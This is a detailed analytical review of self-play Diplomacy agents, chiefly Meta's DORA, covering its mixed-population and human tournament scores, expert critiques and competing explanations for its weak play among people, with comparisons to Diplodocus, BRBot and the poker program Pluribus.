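and attacks. A human who sees the threat will usually guard the center, and then the attack fails.

Now suppose that leaving the center open costs the neighbor 10 points on average. With the two penalties used to train Diplodocus-High, a neighbor with λ = 0.1 leaves it open about 20% of the time, and one with λ = 0.01 almost never does. The average is about 10%, so the attack is worth

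0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points.

Diplodocus-High would not attack. It still predicts that neighbors will follow human habits when the alternatives are about equally good, but it predicts far fewer serious mistakes.

BRBot's value network has a similar problem, because it learns what positions are worth if the other players continue to blunder. Bakhtin and colleagues mention stalemate lines, defensive formations that can hold off a stronger enemy if the defenders give exactly the right orders. An imitation model may get one order wrong and let the attacker through, so a network trained on its games will overestimate the attacker's chances.

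BRBot, the best-reply program that Gray and colleagues built in 2020, was better than SearchBot at exploiting the imitation model's habits but worse against opponents who had fewer of them. It averaged 69.3% against six copies of the imitation model, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%, but fell below an even share against six SearchBots.

Results from chess give some support to the idea that imitation plus planning models people better than imitation alone. Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia, a family of networks trained to imitate human chess players. For players rated around 1900, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, a small gain but far larger than the margin of error. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL didn't clearly predict human orders better than the imitation model did.

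### The mixed-population test

Bakhtin and colleagues compared all these agents in the same kind of mixed games in which DORA averaged 13%. Each agent's average is over 1,000 games, with a standard error of one percentage point. DNVI uses DORA's learning method but starts from human data. DNVI-NPU also keeps the network that proposes moves in training games fixed.

| Agent | Networks | Average score |
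|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | New | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | New | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | New | 20% |
| BRBot | New | 18% |
| DNVI | New | 15% |
| HedgeBot (search with a human imitation model) | New | 14% |
| DORA | New | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | Older, as published | 9% |
| SearchBot | Older, as published | 7% |
| DeepMind's imitation model | Older, as published | 6% |

The seven agents with new networks share the same design, so comparing them is fairest. Starting from human play helped little on its own, since DNVI's two-point lead over DORA could be chance. Keeping the human proposals during training added another five points, and the Diplodocus agents scored eight or nine points more than that. But Diplodocus also uses a different search in test games, so the table doesn't separate the effect of its training from the effect of that search.

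The low scores of FPPI-2 and SearchBot are weaker evidence about their methods. In Jacob and colleagues' pool, regret matching with newer networks scored more than twice as much as SearchBot did with its old ones. FPPI-2 might also have gained from newer networks, so its 9% score doesn't show that DeepMind's training method is worse than DORA's.

The choice of opponents also favors Diplodocus. Five of the eight human-based baselines choose their moves with the same search, using a set of penalties, that Diplodocus uses to predict its neighbors. Four of them run this search on networks trained only on human games, and the fifth runs it on networks trained by self-play with a fairly high penalty. Another two baselines use regret matching, and the last is a one-turn best response to an imitation model. Diplodocus therefore predicts most of its opponents unusually accurately, whereas BRBot assumes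 they all play like an imitation model and DORA assumes they play like DORA.

The test is therefore good evidence that Diplodocus plays well in games with Meta's human-like programs. It is weaker evidence about games with people, who may not play like any of these baselines. Bakhtin and colleagues then tested four of the agents in games with humans.

### Cicero and later agents

Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the ordinary game with messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022) describes how it learned from human games and used a version of piKL to choose its orders. Cicero therefore doesn't show what self-play can do without human data, and neither does DipLLM, a no-press agent described in *DipLLM* (2025). Xu, Chai and colleagues built it by training a large language model to choose orders one unit at a time. They used DipNet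 to generate the training games and as the anchor policy for piKL, so DipLLM learned from human games indirectly. In a population of five programs, all playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, DNVI 6.6% and DORA 5.7%. Xu and colleagues mainly tested DipLLM against other programs, not people. Other recent work, such as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), tests language models in the game with messages, where players can tell each other which unit should move and which should support.

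## DORA and three other agents in games with human players

The only published results for seven-player DORA playing with people come from a tournament that Meta held between December 2021 and April 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA and three agents that had learned from human games: BRBot, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. The same retrained version of DORA had played in the mixed games with programs, so an outdated network can't explain a difference in scores.

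### How the tournament worked

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Every game had six humans and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. The humans knew that one player was a program, but all players were anonymous until the game ended. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that attacking the bot would be a simple way for humans who can't talk to each other to coordinate, and anonymity was meant to make this harder.

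Players had five minutes per turn, and scores followed the sum-of-squares system. To keep games to a few hours, each one could end at random. A game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance each year from 1913. If nobody won first, a game would last about 11 game years on average, and 41% of games would still be running after the start of 1912. Players knew these odds but not when their own game would end, so they could not plan to betray an ally on the last turn, when the ally would have no chance to retaliate. All four agents had trained under the same rule.

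Appen, the contractor that ran the games, mistakenly ended roughly the first 80 artificially early, so too many of them stopped between 1909 and 1911. The researchers corrected this once they noticed it.

Appen paid the players about $15 an hour, according to *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* (2021–2022), a thread on the webDiplomacy forum. Paying for results would have given people a reason to cheat by teaming up in secret. The tournament page on webDiplomacy also promised players $10 for each game they played until it ended or they were eliminated. The hourly pay stopped when a player was eliminated, so players had a small financial incentive to survive but none to win.

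People who cared about winning could still compete for a place in the tournament ranking. The organizers divided the sum of a player's scores by the number of games plus three, so that one lucky game wouldn't put anybody at the top. If a player dropped out mid-game, the final score counted for that player and not for the substitute, so some of the human records in this ranking may include turns that a substitute played.

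### The scores

The table shows the four agents and some of the humans. Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants who had played at least five games, 39 of them human, by an Elo rating that accounts for opponents and starting countries. The margins are standard errors.

| Rank | Player | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
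| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 7 | Human | 102 | 18% ± 8% | 8 |
| 8 | Human | 96 | 17% ± 3% | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
| 43 | Human | −187 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

DORA's average score of 13% is 1.3 points below the even share of 14.3%, which is less than half a standard error. DORA played only 50 games, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 19%, and the score alone doesn't show that it was worse than an average player.

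DORA was weaker than the best agents in these games. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA. The standard error of that difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the gap is nearly three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. BRBot's 10-point lead over DORA is less certain, at two standard errors.

The average scores of BRBot and the two Diplodocus agents are too close to rank them, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Two people averaged higher than either Diplodocus agent, at 35% and 29%, but the first had played only two games and the second only one.

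DORA also looks average compared with the humans. The four agents averaged about 22%, which left about 78% for the six humans in each game, or 13.0% each, as much as DORA earned. But each human faced one agent, usually a strong one, while DORA's opponents were all human. The humans averaged 14.5% in DORA's games, compared with 12.2% in the games with Diplodocus-High.

This may be one reason why DORA does worse in the Elo ranking, where 28 of the 39 regular human players are ahead of it. Its exact rank doesn't mean much, though, because a change of one standard error in its average score would have moved its rating by about 45 points, which could have changed its rank by several places.

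The rating model assumes that a player's expected share of the score is proportional to

10^((rating + country bonus) / 400).

The researchers estimated the country bonuses from the same 200 games. France had the largest, at +59, and England the smallest, at −43. By these figures, if all seven players were equally good, the one playing France would average about 20% and the one playing England about 11%.

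These corrections widened the gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High. If a player scores p against six equal opponents, its strength relative to one of them is 6p / (1 − p). This gives 2.2 for Diplodocus-High and 0.9 for DORA, so Diplodocus-High is about 2.5 times as strong by raw score. The 201-point difference between their ratings corresponds to a factor of 3.2. DORA therefore seems to have had slightly easier opponents or better countries than Diplodocus-High, even though it scored half as much.

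DORA's score is far below what the 2021 tests would suggest, in which a lone SearchBot or DipNet scored almost nothing among six DORAs. Anybody who took those results as a measure of strength would have expected DORA to do very well among people. Its results in mixed games with human-like programs were a much better guide:

| Agent | Among human-like programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
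| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Only BRBot's two scores differ by more than one standard error, and even that difference could easily be chance.

### Did DORA and Diplodocus face the same players?

All four agents played people from the same group, but probably not in the same weeks. When the tournament ended, an organizer wrote in *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* that they had added a couple of "baseline" bots for the second half to compare with the main one. In a later comment on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, a member of Meta's team directed readers to Diplodocus's games under the tournament's first round.

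webDiplomacy lists a little over 100 finished games in that round, nearly all from before the last week of February 2022. The second round ran until April. This fits 100 games for the two versions of Diplodocus, followed by 100 for BRBot and DORA, although no source states the order explicitly.

If this is right, the games that Appen ended too early were all Diplodocus games, and DORA played under the intended rules. A shorter game gives a strong player less time to build a lead, so the mistake is more likely to have reduced Diplodocus's advantage over DORA than to have created it.

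The order of play could also have hurt DORA, because by the second round many of the humans had weeks of practice at this fast version of the game. But BRBot would have faced the same practiced players, and it averaged 23%. BRBot's lead over DORA is therefore probably the fairest comparison in the tournament, though it is smaller and less certain than Diplodocus's lead.

The human players noticed the change before the organizers told them. One wrote that the bot now seemed "way different (and weaker)", and another joked that Meta had replaced a very strong bot with one that would lose 90% of its games. Neither knew that there were two new bots, so their remarks aren't evidence about DORA in particular.

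The organizer concluded that the two baseline bots, DORA and BRBot, couldn't beat strong humans. That is fair to DORA but harsh on BRBot, which finished ahead of all but three of the 39 regular human players.

### What three experts thought of DORA

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to review games from the tournament. Each expert received seven games per agent, one for each country the agent played. No two experts saw the same games, so together they covered 21 of each agent's 50 games. The researchers replaced the agents' names with labels such as "Agent1" so the experts didn't know which agent they were judging.

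The next table condenses their answers to two questions, about the agent's overall strength and about its ability to cooperate.

| Agent | Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Strength | Not great | Very weak | Poor |
| | Cooperation | Tries, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |
| BRBot | Strength | Better than an average human | Fairly weak | Middling |
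| | Cooperation | Able, but overdoes it | Poor | Poor |
| Diplodocus-High | Strength | Practical but boring | Strong | Generally strong |
| | Cooperation | Low | Very strong | Good |
| Diplodocus-Low | Strength | Exceptional | Very weak | Very strong |
| | Cooperation | Pretty good | Poor | Good |

DORA is the only agent whose strength all three experts rated as poor. They also described similar faults in how it dealt with its neighbors.

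The first expert thought that DORA tried to cooperate. Some of its support orders signaled moves for a neighbor to make, and the expert found these signals "pretty good". But DORA seemed to misjudge humans' likely moves. In its game as Turkey, for example, it repeatedly ordered its units as if Russia wouldn't attack.

One would expect this kind of mistake, since DORA plans as if its neighbors were DORAs too. Another DORA playing Russia might well have stayed away from Turkey in the same position, but the human did not. DORA cannot learn from this during a game because its networks stay fixed.

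The first expert also thought that DORA failed to allow for vindictiveness. People who have been attacked may strike back even when another move would gain them more. A copy of DORA chooses its orders each turn from its estimates of the final score, so it will stop fighting a neighbor as soon as it estimates that peace would score higher. Self-play would therefore give DORA little practice against players who keep fighting out of anger.

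The third expert saw DORA attack too many players at once, without accounting for the fact that this would turn them all against it. It annoyed many of its neighbors and did badly as a result. This expert also saw occasional good supports but many bad ones. According to the second expert, DORA routinely started fights it couldn't win alone, without looking for the support it needed, and failed to support potential allies in ways that would have helped.

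Other criticisms were about plain mistakes. The first expert called DORA's opening as Russia "bonkers" and its defense as Turkey poor. In one game as France, DORA attacked Italy, its only ally. The third expert noted easily avoidable blunders even where DORA was working alone, which are hard to attribute to unfamiliar conventions. A poor defense is more ambiguous, since a player who wrongly guesses where an attack will come from also ends up with units in the wrong places.

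The researchers asked the three experts which agent they would most like to cooperate with, and all three named a version of Diplodocus. But the first expert added that they would love to have DORA in a game, because they would expect their own chances of an outright win "to go up dramatically", and that it would be fun as long as DORA was attacking somebody else.

By this account, DORA may be a poor ally but still help a strong player elsewhere on the board. The game records weakly support this. On webDiplomacy, 8 of the roughly 110 games in the first round ended with an outright winner, compared with at least 12 of about 90 in the second, when DORA and BRBot were probably playing. However, the numbers are small, and the first round's shortened games gave players less time to reach 18 centers. Some of the winners may also have been agents.

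The reviews have limits too. The experts could see how each game went, and it is easier to find mistakes in a loser's play. They also didn't rate any human players in the same way. DORA scored about as much as a typical human seat, so a blind review of an average human might have found just as many blunders. The experts do describe how DORA went wrong, which the scores can't show.

### Where the experts disagreed

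The experts agreed much less about the other agents. The second expert called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", the same words this expert used for DORA, although Diplodocus-Low scored twice as much in the tournament. It seemed to abandon its position for dubious adventures. In one game, it was playing England and had units in Portugal while a German unit was in Edinburgh, one of England's home centers. The first expert thought the agent was exceptional and praised its recoveries from losing positions. The third thought some of its moves were stronger than anything a human would play.

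The experts also disagreed about how well Diplodocus-High cooperates. The first saw little effort to work with anybody, while the second saw a very strong ability to do so. The third thought it was good at signaling but stubborn, because it kept proposing the same alliance to a neighbor who had already declined.

Each expert saw different games, so some of this disagreement may reflect differences between the games rather than the agents. Seven games are very few for judging an agent that randomizes its orders and plays a different country each time. One expert's opinion of one agent is therefore weak evidence. The criticisms of DORA are more convincing because three people made them independently, about different games.

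BRBot's reviews show that an agent can score well among people without cooperating well. It averaged 23%, but two experts rated its cooperation as poor. According to the first expert, it signaled friendship to all its neighbors at once, which made the signals meaningless, and it still attacked them when it had the chance. The third noticed that it sometimes gave support that seemed to invite an ally to take BRBot's own centers. But the first also thought its tactics were at least as good as a human's, and the second saw it profit from its neighbors' severe mistakes. Cooperating as poorly as BRBot did is therefore not enough to limit an agent's score to 13%.

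*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of allying with one of these agents, as recalled by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta on Cicero and played in tournaments against Diplodocus. In one game he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centers, which players of no-press games usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and kept supporting his units to hold. These supports had no tactical purpose, and he understood them as an offer to work together. He accepted and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

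Diplodocus used signals that a human could read, and Zijlstra reacted in the way that helped it. He did badly out of the alliance, so the agent scores well but is a bad partner. DORA, by contrast, sent reasonable signals but misjudged what its neighbors would do next, at least in the first expert's games.

Zijlstra also describes play that no experienced human would have taught the agent. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and went for Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most human players of France didn't, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland, so it couldn't build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

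These are one person's memories of a few games, and experts remember the surprising ones. Still, these memories suggest that an agent can play in ways humans find strange and do very well among them, as long as it correctly predicts how they will respond. DORA's unusual style is therefore not enough to explain its score either.

### What nobody measured

Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how DORA's allies fared. Humans averaged 14.5% in its games, but that figure combines neighbors it supported, neighbors it attacked and players on the far side of the map. They also did not report how often DORA supported other players' units, or how often those units made the supported move. The claim that DORA was a bad ally therefore depends on what the three experts noticed in 21 games.

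It is also unclear whether people deliberately exploited DORA. They didn't know which seat it had, but a player who makes strange supports and attacks everybody may be easy to recognize after a few turns. The remarks about the weaker bot suggest that players could identify it once a game was over, and they could then have studied its orders. One person played 57 games in the tournament and another 51, so they had many chances to learn an agent's habits. The researchers report no survey asking players after each game which seat they thought was the bot and whether they had treated it differently.

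The fifty games also included only one version of DORA, so they can't show how much results with people vary between training runs. Two runs had already produced agents that each did badly among copies of the other, and a third might produce an agent whose habits are better or worse suited to playing with people.

The tournament also does not isolate the effect of learning without human games, because Diplodocus differs from DORA in several ways besides its start from human games. DNVI and DNVI-NPU are much closer to DORA and would have helped to separate these effects, but Meta tested them only against other programs.

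A search of the research literature turned up no other games between people and a seven-player no-press agent trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues included DORA in their 2025 comparison, but all the players were programs, and Zijlstra's recollections are about Diplodocus and Cicero.

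## Incompatible conventions or weak play: testing the explanations

DORA's average score in games with people was 13%, half that of Diplodocus and close to the 14.3% that an even split among seven players would give. Incompatible conventions could explain this result, but so could weak play or a failure to foresee how people react to being attacked. These explanations predict different results in other tests, and researchers have already run some of them.

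### Incompatible conventions

If incompatible conventions are the problem, DORA should do badly among players with different conventions, even if they are no stronger than it is. This happened with the two separately trained DORAs, each of which scored well below an even share when playing against copies of the other.

DORA's games with DNVI-NPU, which started from human games, point the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues reported these average scores in 2021:

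| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six copies of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

When DORA and DNVI-NPU play each other, neither has a clear advantage, because the one-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. Among the human-like programs DipNet and SearchBot, however, DNVI-NPU scores two to three times as much as DORA. Starting from human play seems to have given it habits that help among those programs but not among DORAs.

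Adding one number to the simple strength model gives a rough idea of the size of the mismatch. Suppose an agent keeps only a fraction f of its strength when it is alone among strangers, and f is the same for both agents in a pair. If the lone agent has strength a and each of the others has strength b, then

lone agent's score = f × a / (f × a + 6b).

If A scores p among six B's, and B scores q among six A's, the two results together give

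f = 6 × √[p × q / ((1 − p) × (1 − q))].

For the two DORAs, p is 7.5% and q is 3.2%, so f is 0.31. This means that each DORA, when playing among copies of the other, performs as if it had lost more than two-thirds of its strength.

| Pair | Strength kept among strangers | Estimated difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot and the 2020 best-reply program | 97% | SearchBot 1.3 times as strong |
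| SearchBot and DipNet | 53% | SearchBot 11 times as strong |
| DNVI-NPU and SearchBot | 32% | DNVI-NPU 11 times as strong |
| The two DORAs | 31% | Original run 1.6 times as strong |
| DORA and SearchBot | 22% | DORA 3.3 times as strong |
| DORA and DNVI-NPU | 16% | DNVI-NPU 1.2 times as strong |

These estimates are rough and not quite consistent. If DNVI-NPU is 11 times as strong as SearchBot and DORA is 3.3 times as strong, DNVI-NPU should be about three times as strong as DORA, but their direct games suggest they are nearly equal. The fraction f also covers every disadvantage of being the outsider, including misjudged positions. SearchBot and DipNet both learned from human games, yet each still loses almost half its strength when it plays among copies of the other.

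DORA scored 13% among people, much better than either DORA did among six copies of the other. This is the main evidence against a severe clash with human conventions. One possible reason for the difference is that six humans don't form a bloc as six copies do, because they learned the game separately and have to work out each other's intentions too. People can also adjust during a game to a neighbor who plays strangely, which a fixed network can't do.

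The expert reviewers saw DORA give many bad supports, as the incompatible-conventions explanation predicts. But a support can fail either because DORA and the other players followed different conventions or because the order was poor.

### Weak play

If DORA is simply weak, it should make mistakes that have nothing to do with allies, and any gain in skill should raise its score whoever the other players are. The experts did see blunders that no ally could have caused. The late phase of double-oracle training also provides good evidence that more skill helped.

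That phase lengthened training by only a fifth, but it more than doubled a from-scratch agent's score against six SearchBots and also raised its score against six DipNets. Both gains are nearly three standard errors. Under the simple strength model, the agent became 2.4 times as strong based on the SearchBot games and 1.8 times as strong based on the DipNet games.

Better cooperation probably explains little of this gain, because the double-oracle step improves one player's orders at a time while the others' strategies stay fixed. It can find a support for a move that a neighbor already tends to make, but it misses plans that require two players to change together. A support does nothing unless the neighbor orders the move, and the move may fail without the support, so neither order looks useful alone. The agent more likely learned to coordinate its own units and to respond better to its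 copies' existing habits. No human games were involved, so it could have moved closer to human conventions only by accident.

Weak play therefore explains part of the early agent's poor results. It is less clear how much of this weakness remained in the final DORA, which trained for 600,000 updates instead of 360,000. The final DORA scored 22.8% among DipNets, hardly more than the earlier agent's 21.9%.

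A larger network doesn't seem to have solved the problem either. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues retrained seven-player DORA with ten-layer networks instead of five-layer ones, and this version averaged 13% both among human-like programs and among people. The programs it faced were stronger than those of 2021, so the larger network may have helped more than is apparent from these scores.

Weakness alone also can't explain why a lone SearchBot does so badly among six DORAs.

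### Could more training make things worse?

Agents that started from human games did worse among human-like programs as self-play continued, while agents trained from scratch did better. The table shows average scores from 2021, with standard errors of about one to three points.

| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
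| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| From scratch, no double oracle | 300,000 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| From scratch, double oracle added | 360,000 | 21.9% | 8.0% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

DNVI-NPU's losses of 10 and 8 points are each about two and a half standard errors. DNVI's smaller losses could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction.

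Falling scores could also mean that training was making the agents worse at the game in general. To check more directly for drift from human play, Bakhtin and colleagues measured in 2022 how often each network's top-ranked orders matched those of humans in roughly 630 games held out from training. DNVI and DORA moved away from human play as training progressed. Diplodocus-High still predicted human orders well, and its score among human-like opponents rose.

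A variant of DNVI-NPU that kept its value network but took candidate orders from the human imitation model, even in test games, shows why drift is hard to avoid. Between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, the variant's score among six SearchBots fell only from 25.7% to 22.9%, which could be due to chance. But it was weaker than the normal DNVI-NPU at every stage. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that training the proposal network strengthens the agent, but that using it in the training games lets the agent drift too easily from human-compatible play.

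DORA didn't start with human habits, so drifting away from them can't harm it in the same way. Better tactics should help it against any players, but better coordination with copies of itself is of little use among people and may lead it to make moves that depend on support it won't get. So far, the benefits seem to have outweighed the harm.

By the end of these runs, DNVI had fallen to 25.3% among DipNets and DORA had risen to 22.8%. In the mixed games of 2022, the retrained DNVI scored 15% and the retrained DORA 13%. The benefit of starting from human play may therefore fade unless something, such as Diplodocus's fixed anchor policy, keeps the agent close to it. Longer runs of both agents would test this.

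### A wrong model of people

As one of the experts suggested, DORA may underestimate how often people seek revenge, because it expects every player to maximize its score.

Suppose DORA is considering an attack on a neighbor. It will gain 4 points if the neighbor soon makes peace and lose 6 if the neighbor fights on (these numbers are invented). If DORA thinks that there is a 90% chance of peace, it expects

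0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = +3 points

and attacks. If people actually make peace only half the time, the attack is worth

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 point.

DORA would then start too many wars, which is what the experts described.

The networks' inputs may contribute to this. DORA's input includes the current position, the previous one and the recent orders, but not the whole history of the game. A human neighbor can retaliate for an attack from years earlier, whereas copies of DORA can't unless the position still reflects it. When DORA plays a human, its input may therefore lack the reason for the neighbor's hostility.

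But Diplodocus has similarly limited inputs and still averaged 26% to 27% among people. One expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low also appeared to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before its signals had worked. An agent can therefore do well without a long memory or lasting alliances if it has learned from human games how people usually react.

DORA averaged 13% both among people and among programs that don't get angry. If revenge were the main reason for its low score, it should have done worse among people. This is perhaps the best evidence against a large effect, but it isn't conclusive, because DORA's score among people has a standard error of three points and weaker human tactics could have offset the harm from grudges. The human-like programs also learned from games in which people retaliated, so they may have copied some of that behavior.

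Revenge can be rational, because a player who reliably strikes back gives others a reason not to attack. Retaliation can therefore be a convention, and a group of players who all expect it will have fewer wars than a group who don't. If so, DORA failed to foresee revenge because retaliation is one of the conventions it never learned.

### How to tell the explanations apart

DORA can have poor tactics, unfamiliar conventions and a wrong model of human anger at the same time. Its score among people isn't enough to distinguish these problems, because strength can make up for a poor fit. In the strength model, a score of 13% means that DORA's strength multiplied by f is about 0.9 times the strength of an average opponent. DORA could therefore be slightly weaker than these people and fit in perfectly (f = 1), or about four times as strong and fit in as badly as it does with SearchBot (f = 0.22).

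Games with one human and six DORAs would help decide between these two cases. If weak play is the whole explanation, an average human would score about 16% under the model. If DORA is four times as strong and the mismatch is as bad as with SearchBot, the human would score about 1%. Gray and colleagues ran 35 games of this kind with SearchBot, enough to tell such different results apart. The human should have had little practice against DORA, because practice could teach them its conventions.

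Researchers could also learn from the 50 games DORA has already played with people by having it predict each human's orders and checking where it was most wrong. Frequent mistakes about which unit a friendly neighbor would move would suggest conventions, while mistakes that mostly followed DORA's own attacks would suggest revenge.

A further experiment would have DORA use a human imitation model to predict the other players' orders, while keeping its own value network and candidate orders. If its score among people rose sharply, that would mean wrong predictions had been holding it back. Little or no improvement would be harder to interpret, because DORA's value network would still evaluate positions as if copies of DORA would play the rest of the game.

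### Why self-play was enough in six-player poker

Self-play can succeed in games with more than two players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program that learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em from scratch and beat professionals. Facebook AI (2019) called it the first program to beat top humans in a complex game with more than two players or teams.

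Pluribus learned by Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization, which applies regret matching to each decision one player makes in a simulated hand. Training took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time. The program simplified the game by considering only a few bet sizes at a time and treating similar hands as the same.

During play, Pluribus searched for a better strategy than this precomputed one. Each player in the search could choose among four ways to continue: Pluribus's own strategy, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This protected Pluribus against assuming that the others would play exactly as it would. DORA lacks that protection because its search and rollouts treat every opponent as another DORA. The programs' designs, rather than the games, may therefore explain part of the difference between the two results.

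Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus both as one player against five professionals and as five copies against one professional. Each professional had won more than $1 million at poker. The researchers measured the program's winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the forced bet that sets the stakes of a hand.

| Players at the table | Hands | Pluribus's average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
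|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 ± 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 ± 15 |

The margins are standard errors, after a correction for luck. A win of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand is nearly five big blinds per hundred hands, which Brown and Sandholm call a very high rate. Each result is only about two standard errors above zero, but the results are consistent. Pluribus won both as the outsider and in the majority, as a stronger player should, whereas DORA did well against SearchBot only when it was in the majority.

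In theory, six-player poker has the same problem of multiple equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player picks a point from a different arrangement, they probably won't be evenly spaced.

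Anthony and colleagues give two reasons why this matters less in poker. Players often fold early until only two remain, which makes the hand much closer to a two-player zero-sum game, and the rules forbid collusion. Diplomacy rarely comes down to two players, and alliances are crucial.

Poker also has no equivalent of a support order. A player can't add chips to another player's bet to help that player win the hand, so no one needs a partner who understands the plan. Pluribus could therefore play in unfamiliar ways without doing worse as a result. Like professionals, it usually avoided merely calling the big blind, which it tried early in self-play and gradually gave up. But it made "donk bets", which open a betting round after the player ended the previous one with a call, far more often than professionals do. If such a bet is good, it works even when the other players have never seen it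 before, whereas an unfamiliar support in Diplomacy works only if the other player makes the matching move.

Bakhtin and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2022. They called six-player poker "highly adversarial" and cited earlier work on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where agents trained by simple self-play without human data played poorly with people. Diplomacy lies between the two, since it rewards cooperation but only one player can win outright.

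### Can people exploit self-play agents?

It is harder to show that people can exploit self-play agents than that trained programs can. The programs that exploited two-player DORA and DeepMind's agents so well had samples of those agents' strategies, which people don't get.

Expert opinion isn't a reliable substitute. The expert who expected to win outright more often with DORA on the board also thought Diplodocus-Low was "potentially exploitable", because players could predict what would make it change alliances. But Diplodocus-Low averaged 26%, so any such weakness is either hard to exploit or does little harm to its results. In 2020 Anthony and colleagues wrote that people can exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after a few games, but gave no figures or source.

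Brown and Sandholm report that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top humans at first, but that humans learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest that this may be because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Seven-player DORA's training has no such guarantee either, but neither does that of the poker program Pluribus, and professionals don't seem to have found a weakness in Pluribus. Its opponents kept the same aliases throughout the 12-day experiment with five professionals at the table, so they could follow its habits. Its results stayed fairly steady, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the professionals found nothing to exploit.

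DORA's anonymous tournament games can't provide similar evidence, and Bakhtin and colleagues didn't report whether its results got worse over time. Its human opponents averaged only 0.2 points above an even share, so as a group they could have exploited it only slightly, though one neighbor could still have gained a lot. To measure exploitation, researchers would need to have the same people play a series of games knowing which seat was DORA's, and check whether their scores rose with practice.
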